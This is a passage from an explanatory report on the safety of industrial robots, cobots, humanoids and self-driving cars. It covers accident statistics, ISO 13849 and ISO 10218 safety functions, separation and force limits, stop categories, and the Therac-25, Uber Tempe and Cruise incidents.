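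An earlier announcement by NIOSH (2017) gave a higher figure, 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. According to Paraventi, this came from unpublished keyword searches of the same census. The most likely explanation is that many of the 61 descriptions contained a keyword but failed Layne's check that a robot was involved. Similarly, the accidents filed under "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a death from natural causes and a finger lost while removing a tyre from its rim. The two searches may also have used different keywords or definitions, which is hard to check without the earlier analysis. NIOSH now uses the figure of 41 in *Robotics in the Workplace*.

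Workers have continued to die in robot accidents since the period Layne studied. OSHA's list includes a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot in September 2022 and another who died of chest injuries from a robot arm in February 2024.

### Injuries that workers survived

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents involving robots between 2015 and 2022, using the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly fractures to the legs and feet.

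This pattern reflects what each machine can reach. An arm traps a hand or hits someone leaning in, while a vehicle hits whatever is near the floor. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, since a sensor that detects only whole people may miss fingers reaching through a gap.

Most recorded injuries are milder. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020, of which 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Fixed robots accounted for 87% of claims and mobile ones for 6%. Nearly a fifth of claims involved a robot without power. A similar share came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, which a better control program would not prevent.

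The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may be part of the reason. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, though 2020 was a pandemic year.

### What counts without exposure cannot show

Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) presents Layne's figures on a slide headed "Traditional robots have a good safety record". The heading has some support, since deaths stayed fairly steady while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. But calculating a death rate requires the hours that American workers spent near robots, and worldwide installations are a poor substitute for those hours.

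Without them, the counts cannot show that stationary robots are more dangerous than mobile ones, because there may simply have been many more stationary robots. They also leave the danger of maintenance very uncertain. Suppose that maintenance made up 1% of the hours people spent around robots but 59% of the deaths. An hour of maintenance would then be about 140 times as deadly as any other hour:

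(0.59 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (0.41 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 142

If maintenance made up 20% of the hours, the ratio would be only about six. The same 41 deaths are compatible with both.

Some studies do report accident or injury rates. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, though this is a rate per machine rather than per hour of contact. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes research that compared robot use with injury rates at US workplaces between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. That result covers all work injuries, including those that robots prevent by taking over dangerous jobs, so a factory's overall injury rate can fall while its robots still endanger the people who repair them.

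### Why people cross the barrier

Sanderson and colleagues saw a common pattern in the 1984 death and the four Japanese ones. All five victims were experienced, entered the robot's envelope to fix what they thought was a problem, and bypassed an existing safety measure. The robot struck each of them from behind and pushed or crushed them against another object. Most of the people who died near robots probably had a practical reason to be there. Five cases are few, but Layne's maintenance figures and his descriptions of jams and dirty sensors also support this.

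It is less certain that most of them crossed a barrier. Only ten of Layne's 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain. In the rest, there may have been no barrier, or the writer may not have mentioned it.

Fences could be working well even if every victim had crossed one. A fence that stops everyone who wanders too close leaves only deliberate entries to cause accidents, so people who went in on purpose should make up a high share of the deaths.

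The weakness of separation is that it covers normal production better than the interruptions to it. A simple product separates the causes:

expected deaths = number of entries × chance that the power is on × chance that the robot then kills someone

Fences reduce how often people enter a robot's work area, and lockout reduces the chance that the robot has power while someone is inside. If both fail, that person's safety depends on what the robot's program makes it do next.

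The program also affects how often people enter the fenced area. If a robot jams ten times a day, workers have ten reasons to go in, and each time they may be tempted to skip the lockout to save a few minutes. An AI system that often drops parts could make a fenced robot more dangerous even if it never makes the robot move dangerously. So the program of a fenced robot still has to be dependable, though much less so than if people worked beside the robot all day.

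### Robots outside the fence

NIOSH notes that its research in the 1980s covered only robots that worked in isolation, such as in cages or cells. Many newer machines are useful because they share space with people. Driverless carts and forklifts have to travel where people work, so they use sensors to detect anyone in the way. The sensors must work every time someone steps in front of a vehicle.

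In 2015 a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State heard an alarm from a laser-guided forklift that had detected an obstruction. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) reports that he probably tried to remove a piece of plastic from its forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was likely bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work, as designed, and lowered its forks, crushing him.

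As in the older accidents, a worker had gone in to fix a problem, but this time there was no fence to cross. The manufacturer's instructions called for an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstruction, but the machine did not enforce this step, so the worker's life depended on remembering it. Close contact is dangerous even without autonomy. Schoonover and colleagues also describe a demolition robot that pinned its operator against a wall after he bumped the remote control on his waist against the machine.

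There is still little evidence on newer warehouse robots. OSHA's list includes a January 2020 accident in which a "robot pusher" repeatedly struck a warehouse worker's feet. Sanders and colleagues identified 23 accidents with mobile robots, too few to compare designs. Mobile robots caused 30% of the accidents in that study but 17% of the deaths in Layne's. This could mean that mobile robots are becoming more common or that they tend to injure rather than kill, but the two datasets also cover different periods.

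Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms designed to work next to people without a fence, with limits on their force or on how close they may come to a person while moving. Suresh and colleagues classified 76% of the Ohio claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This is weak evidence about cobots, because the category covered collaborative applications such as assembly, material handling and welding. The reviewers also had to judge each case from one to three sentences, and more than half of the claims had too little information to tell whether the robot had a cage.

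Humanoids separate people and robots even less, because their makers want them to do human jobs in places built for people. In 2026, Mint carried a report by John Keilman on two mishaps that had spread widely online. One humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers told Keilman they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

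That statement is mildly reassuring at best, because the makers have an interest in the answer and humanoids are only beginning to enter workplaces. Even a high rate of serious injury might not have produced a case yet. The two mishaps are not evidence of a high rate, but they show that humanoids already perform within reach of the public, including children who cannot judge the risk. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds and can fall on somebody if they lose power.

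Brad Porter, whose company Cobot builds wheeled robots with arms, told Keilman that people should keep the risks in perspective. His machines move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. Noble Machines wants to send humanoids to work near toxic chemicals and heavy machinery so that people can stay away.

At least one humanoid maker, Agility, still relies on a physical barrier. Its robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, which gives people the same protection they would have from a welding arm. Some companies plan to put humanoids in homes, where caging the robots would defeat the purpose of having them.

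## Safety functions that do not rely on the robot's controller

When people and a robot share a room without a fence, engineers usually add a separate system to keep the robot from injuring them. If the robot's own program did this, every fault in the program would also be a fault in the protection. The separate system has a much smaller job than the program. For example, a laser scanner might sweep the floor around a robot arm, while a simple circuit cuts power to the motors if anyone comes too close. Stopping the arm this way is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

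Functional safety is the discipline of designing such functions and showing that they are reliable enough. Like a fence, the scanner and its circuit should work no matter what the robot's program does. A person working next to the arm therefore depends on a few parts that an engineer can examine one by one.

### From a hazard to a safety function

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a guide for the German accident insurers, explains the procedure under ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of a machine's controls that protect people.

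Engineers first list the hazards, assuming the machine has no protection yet. The list includes hazards that arise during setup, cleaning, fault clearing and maintenance. Most of the recorded robot deaths in the United States happened during maintenance. One hazard on the list is that the arm could hit the packer's head.

They then ask three questions about each hazard. Would the injury be slight or serious? Is someone exposed often or for long periods, or only rarely and briefly? Could that person still get out of the way? The packer faces a serious injury and stands there all day, but could probably dodge a slow arm.

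The best remedy is to design the hazard out, for instance by mounting the arm too low to reach anyone's head. Safeguards come next, and warnings and instructions come last. Hauke and colleagues accept warnings and instructions as the main protection only in exceptional cases. Many safeguards need a safety function, such as "if a person is within a set distance, stop the arm". A sensor detects the person, a logic unit processes the signal, and an actuator, here a switch, cuts the power.

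The answers to the three questions also determine how dependable the function must be, on a scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e. A slight injury that is rare and easy to avoid requires only PL a, while a serious injury that is a constant risk and impossible to avoid requires PL e. The function that protects the packer must meet PL d if the arm is slow and PL e if it is fast. PL d is enough only if the arm cannot speed up, so the speed limit must be a safety function too.

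Finally, the engineers calculate which level their design reaches and compare it with the required level. They also check that the finished function does what the machine needs. The checks should continue after installation. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* recommends testing how well the robot stops and comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed the settings.

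### Failures per hour

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, which Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) charts. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it. A scanner that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously. A second standard, IEC 62061, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

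| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | Years of continuous running per failure, at the worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | none | 1.1 |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b | 1 | 11 |
| 1 to 3 in a million | c | 1 | 38 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | 2 | 114 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | 3 | 1,140 |

A million hours is about 114 years, but this is an average over many devices, and any one of them may fail much sooner. If 1,000 robots ran day and night with stops that only just reached PL d, one stop would fail dangerously about every six weeks. Someone would be hurt only if they needed the stop before anybody found the fault.

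A single set of parts cannot reach PL d on durability alone. For all but the most fault-tolerant designs, ISO 13849 gives no credit for an average time to dangerous failure beyond 100 years, or about 1.14 failures per million hours, which is just short of PL d. A designer who needs PL d therefore adds a second channel that can stop the robot if the first fails, or automatic tests that find a fault early. Two channels help little if dirt, heat or a short circuit can disable both, so the standard has a points system for measures against shared causes. A design that relies on such measures must score at least 65 out of 100.

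The failure rates of the sensor, the logic and the switch add up. With invented but plausible figures for the crate-stacking arm:

0.0000002 + 0.00000005 + 0.0000001 = 0.00000035 per hour

This total is within PL d. It has no term for the program that stacks the crates, because that program does not help stop the arm. If the designers replaced the scanner with a foundation model that dangerously missed a person once in 1,000 hours, the total would rise almost 3,000-fold, to ten times the highest rate allowed for PL a.

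### When software replaced the interlocks

These rates describe hardware that breaks or wears out, so a low failure rate is not evidence that the software is correct. Software faults are usually present from installation, and Hauke and colleagues class them with other systematic faults, such as errors of logic or a part of the wrong size. ISO 13849 addresses software faults with rules on how engineers specify, write and test software, and the rules are stricter at higher performance levels.

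The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the best-known case of software replacing hardware protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

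The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on its successor, the Therac-25, because the computer could monitor the hardware. One person had written the Therac-25's software over several years, and some of it came from older models.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed changes made during that time. Leveson and Turner explain that one part of the program positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and indicating that the patient had received too little radiation. She resumed treatment,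 as she normally did when the machine paused.

The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine overdosed a second patient in the same way, and he died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared only when someone edited the prescription fast enough.

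The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were practising on it. Physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed two people in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. The two machines differed in other ways, but few accidents allow such a close comparison between having an independent safety function and lacking one.

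AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 but left out software errors. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion without justifying the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified the machine and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed strange burns, the hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim.

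The US Food and Drug Administration eventually required a hardware interlock on the turntable that positions equipment in the beam. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Edward Miller, an official at the agency, was not certain that all the software problems had been found, but he was confident that the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson and Turner conclude more generally that software "should not be assigned sole responsibility for safety".

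That rule allows software in safety functions, and the German industry association ZVEI notes that manufacturers increasingly use programmable safety systems. The protective program needs to be separate from the working program and small enough to check thoroughly. In practice, this separation can weaken. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) found that software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled those that remained.

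Leveson also objects to the numbers, arguing that nobody can assign a probability to a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to try could fix it. Her counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that can be checked and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the following 54 years. This record supports the programme as a whole, of which excluding probabilities is only one part, but it does show that strong assurance is possible without a predicted failure rate.

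Her objection does not undermine the calculations for scanners and switches, since engineers can measure how often those fail. It is more serious for software and for the choice of safety function. Leveson holds that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The forklift that crushed a dock coordinator in Washington State also worked as designed, and even a sensor that never fails cannot protect someone outside its view.

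### ISO 10218 after the 2025 revision

ISO 13849 applies to machines in general, while ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper and surrounding equipment. The International Organization for Standardization published new versions of both parts in February 2025.

The previous edition required PL d, with a structure that tolerates a single fault, for safety-related control functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now lists the functions separately, with a default level for each:

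- The emergency stop, which ends all hazardous machine functions, needs PL c or SIL 1.
- The protective stop, which a device such as a scanner or gate switch triggers, needs PL d or SIL 2.
- The reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less, needs PL d or SIL 2.

A designer may choose a different level but must justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop has the lowest requirement, probably because a well-designed robot does not depend on it. It only helps if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, whereas the protective stop has to work even when nobody has noticed anything.

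At 250 millimetres per second, an arm needs four seconds to travel a metre. OSHA's manual, which follows the older American standard, gives the same speed limit for a robot when a programmer stands within its reach to teach it.

The revision also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. The standard includes a test of the maximum force a robot's arm can exert, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, so a manufacturer cannot simply declare a robot weak. Most industrial robots fall into Class II, which covers all the others.

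Cybersecurity is another addition, where it affects safety. Failure rates account only for parts that fail by chance, but an intruder who changes the safety settings over a network can disable a protective stop while every component still works.

On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. If a manufacturer follows them, its robot is now presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover. A copyright dispute had put the listing in doubt.

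Many newer robots are outside the scope of Part 2. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, medical uses, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Laboratory automation can fall within the scope because ISO does not count it as medical. A humanoid that clears tables in a home is outside the scope, although its maker could still use the methods.

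### Keeping a distance

ISO 10218 now includes the rules for collaborative robots that ISO first published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. These rules cover two main ways for people and moving robots to share space. Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before it can touch anyone, while power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. The rules also cover guiding the arm by hand.

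With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop when someone comes closer than the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

- *S*h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
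- *S*r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- *S*s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*d and *Z*r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption, while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and steady braking takes another 0.3 seconds. The last three terms add up to 0.3 metres.

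| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margins | given | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The person covers more than half of this distance. Slowing the robot to 250 millimetres per second still cuts the distance to about 0.61 metres with the same brakes, because a slower arm also stops sooner. ISO/TS 15066 allows designers to update the distance continuously as speeds change, or to use a fixed distance based on the worst case.

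If the stop signal had to come from a large AI model that takes two seconds to process an image, the person would walk another 3.2 metres in that time and the robot would travel another 2.0 metres. The required distance between them would grow by 5.2 metres to 6.39 metres, and in most workshops the robot would hardly ever be allowed to move. A model this slow cannot serve as the safety function, however accurate it is.

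Every second of delay adds 2.6 metres, because the person and the robot have a combined speed of 2.6 metres per second. A faster model would add much less, such as 0.62 metres for the 240-millisecond delay for which Physical Intelligence trains π0.7. To qualify, such a model would also need evidence that it misses people rarely enough.

Separate monitors avoid both problems. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes this method as one carried out by observer systems outside the robot. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an example built by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laser scanners tracked people and other moving objects, and the monitor calculated the safe distance and signalled the robot's controller to stop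 or restart the robot. The monitor was not completely independent, because it relied on the robot's own reports of its position and speed. If the robot reported a speed lower than its actual speed, the calculated distance would be too short.

Simple sensors also stop the robot more often than necessary. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing systems treat a driverless cart like a person, so the robot slows or stops when a cart passes. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart and letting carts come closer to the robot, since hitting a cart would cause only financial damage. In their tests, the cameras could detect a person up to four metres away.

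The proposal would save time, but it would make the classifier part of the safety function. Clothing weakens the heat signal, so the system could mistake a well-covered worker for a cart and allow the robot too close. The system in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* raises the same issue, because it uses learned models to locate people and sets the robot's speed accordingly. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that the way a device works often prevents its use as a safety component, but that technologies that once fell short may qualify years later.

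### Limiting the force of contact

An arm that hands a tool to a worker cannot stay a metre away. Power and force limiting allows for occasional contact and restricts how hard the arm can push. IBF Solutions distinguishes clamped contact, where a hand is trapped against a table, from free contact, where the arm knocks an elbow that can move away.

Clamping is more dangerous because the force can continue, as it did in the 1984 die-casting accident. In free contact the force peaks and then fades as the body part moves away. A textbook approximation treats the body part as a spring:

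peak force = *v* × √(*μk*)

*v* is the speed of impact, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum. Suppose the moving part of a robot weighs 15 kilograms and hits a 3-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second. With a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 274 newtons. At 250 millimetres per second, it is about 68 newtons.

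Making the robot ten times heavier raises the first figure only to about 297 newtons, because the light human arm moves out of the way. So for free contact with a limb, limiting the robot's speed helps more than making it lighter. But a heavy robot with strong motors can still hurt someone whose arm is pinned, because it can keep pushing.

Part 2 of ISO 10218 limits both force and pressure. A padded arm that pushes with 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the edge of a metal part pushes with the same force over a tenth of a square centimetre, it exerts 1,000. Force limits matter mostly for broad contact with the arm, and pressure limits for sharp tools and workpieces.

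*The future of robotic disassembly* describes the ISO/TS 15066 limits as the most that people can tolerate in accidental contact. The pressure limits come from research at the University of Mainz, which measured the pressure at which pain began at 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave some margin of safety for workers like those volunteers. The limits are weaker evidence of what is safe for a toddler or a frail grandparent, whom a household robot would also touch.

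The limits also do not cover everything a robot might hold. OSHA warns that even a harmless-looking robot with a three-kilogram payload can do very dangerous work. An arm that meets every force limit can still spill boiling water on someone, and Part 2 does not cover dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

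## Stopping a machine safely

A scanner that stops a machine whenever someone comes near protects people only if the stopped machine is harmless. A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter and hold without unacceptable risk. For most factory machines, the safe state is standing still with the power off. *Fault tolerance*, a page by the safety-controls maker Pilz, explains that designers choose de-energisation because it stops all hazardous movement. In such a design, which engineers call fail-safe, nothing has to work for the machine to reach its safe state, so a blown fuse or a dead computer also stops it.

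Other machines have to keep working to stay safe. When a machine has no safe stopped state, IEEE's *Failure state* calls for a fail-operational design, which uses redundant parts to keep the machine working after a failure. Spacecraft go into a reduced mode that keeps their batteries charged and lets them receive commands from the ground. For road vehicles, Texas Instruments (2020) says a safe state can mean keeping a function running for a defined time after a fault. Power steering, for example, might have to work until the car has pulled off the road.

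### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of collaborative arms, describes what they mean for a robot:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, then removes it once the arm stands still.
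- Category 2 also brakes the arm under control but leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop needs only a switch and working brakes, so Universal Robots uses it when the safety controls themselves have a fault. A category 1 stop also needs the controller to work until the arm is still, and designers often add a timer that cuts the power if braking takes too long. A category 2 stop relies on the controls for as long as it lasts, because a motor that still has power can move again. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB arms, lets installers choose category 0 or 1 for emergency and protective stops, but not category 2.

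How a machine restarts also matters. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that the American standard NFPA 79 requires a reset after a category 0 stop. The forklift that crushed a dock coordinator in Washington State had only paused, and it resumed work without a reset.

The performance levels that ISO 10218 sets for stop functions limit how often a stop may fail, but they do not specify which kind of stop is safe for a particular machine.

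### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most industrial arms have spring-applied brakes that close when the current stops, so the arm stays up without power, but it may still drop its load. A suction gripper can drop a sheet of glass soon after its pump stops, whereas a gripper held shut by springs will keep its grip. If the arm has pinned someone, it stops pushing but the locked brakes hold it in place, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes or move the arm.

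When a surgical robot stops in mid-incision, the patient keeps breathing and bleeding. Holding the instruments still under power, as in category 2, may be best for a few seconds, but a rigidly held blade could tear tissue if the patient moves. A surgeon still has to withdraw the instruments and finish the operation, so the stop is safe only if someone is ready to take over.

A drone that loses power 30 metres up hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at about 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Hovering avoids the fall but drains the battery, so the drone soon has to land, which requires working motors, a good estimate of its position and a clear patch of ground. But cutting the power over an empty field may be better than letting a faulty drone fly on towards a crowd.

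### Robots that fall when switched off

A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so a stop that removes the power can create a hazard. Suppose the robot is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a rigid rod. Its head then reaches the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

This is 28 times the 250 millimetres per second that ISO 10218 allows for reduced speed.

Existing standards do not cover this hazard in industry. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. A new project, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told a conference that the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from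 17 countries, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. Publication is planned for around May 2028. By mid-2026 a committee draft was out for consultation, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project.

According to Franklin, the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the project defines its subject by what happens to a robot without power. The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as needing active control to stay balanced. It can therefore cover four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out household robots and remote-controlled robots. A second part will deal with complete applications.

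Robot makers are finding their own solutions. Mint describes a 176-pound humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics that tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it cannot, it collapses onto itself, which should keep it from toppling onto someone nearby. This is the founder's account rather than an independent test, and it leaves open how well the manoeuvre works if all the joints lose power at once. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics low down. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that controls for coping with falls and broken parts are getting more attention, but that standards lag behind the technology.

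### A person as the fallback

A car that stops in a live traffic lane may be hit from behind, but driving on may also endanger people. Developers testing self-driving cars have often relied on a person in the driver's seat to handle these situations.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator on board. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

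| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator starts to steer |

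The software changed its classification of the woman several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

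During that second the car travelled about 61 feet, which left it roughly 12 feet from the woman. Even then, Uber's software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Had the car instead braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22.3 metres away, its speed at impact would have been

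√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

or about 17 mph. The real figure would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force, but this still suggests how much a stop can help when it comes too late to prevent a crash.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Uber later enabled Volvo's braking in that mode and changed its own software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash.

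### Why human takeover is weak

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked recordings of the remaining operator.

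An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. When police re-created the scene, an officer in the car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. But the operator would have needed to notice the danger without an alarm, after many uneventful trips.

Even attentive people need time to react. In an investigation report released by Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, the engineering consultancy Exponent summarises studies of drivers' response times. Attentive drivers responded to expected hazards in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, while drivers facing unexpected hazards at night took about 2 to 3 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels 73 to 106 feet in the first case and 132 to 198 feet in the second before the brakes have any effect.

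These figures are for people who were already driving. Someone who has only been monitoring the car must also work out what it is doing, so a takeover is unlikely to be faster. Earlier on the Tempe trip, the operator took control three seconds after an alert warned her that the system was disengaging, though that is only one observation and was not an emergency. In the crash, the alarm left her a fifth of a second, less time than even the fastest of these responses takes.

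### Pulling over in San Francisco

A robotaxi without a driver must bring itself to a stop. Its developers usually aim for a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stopped condition, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. Cruise graded its cars' faults from 1 to 5, and a car with more ability left might drive further before stopping. A car could finish its shift with a grade 1 fault and its trip with a grade 2 fault. A grade 3 fault made it pull over, grade 4 made it slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and grade 5 made it stop quickly in its lane.

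On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. It then moved again and dragged her.

The car's software next had to determine where the car had been hit. It relied on the positions of tracked objects just before impact, but the woman was then mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, with only her raised leg in view, and the software wrongly concluded that the impact was on the side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for pulling over to the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

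The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs blocked one of the rear wheels, and the mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered a second stop 5.8 seconds after impact. The car came to rest three seconds later and still had not identified a person underneath. Without the mismatch, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected while the car was pulling over, too late to prevent the movement.

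Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Pulling over after a glancing side impact is a defensible rule, since a stopped car can block traffic and emergency vehicles, a problem San Francisco had already complained about. But the car had just hit something, and the software had lost track of a pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, but the car could still have moved later, whereas nobody could undo the dragging.

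Exponent's findings on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman call for some caution, because Cruise commissioned the work and supplied the data, and the public version is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise and General Motors were also clients of Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report. Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might still have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, which happened 2.9 seconds before its own. Yet Exponent also calculates that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's collision would have prevented contact. Koopman uses that calculation to argue that the robotaxi had enough time to stop.

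### Choosing how to stop

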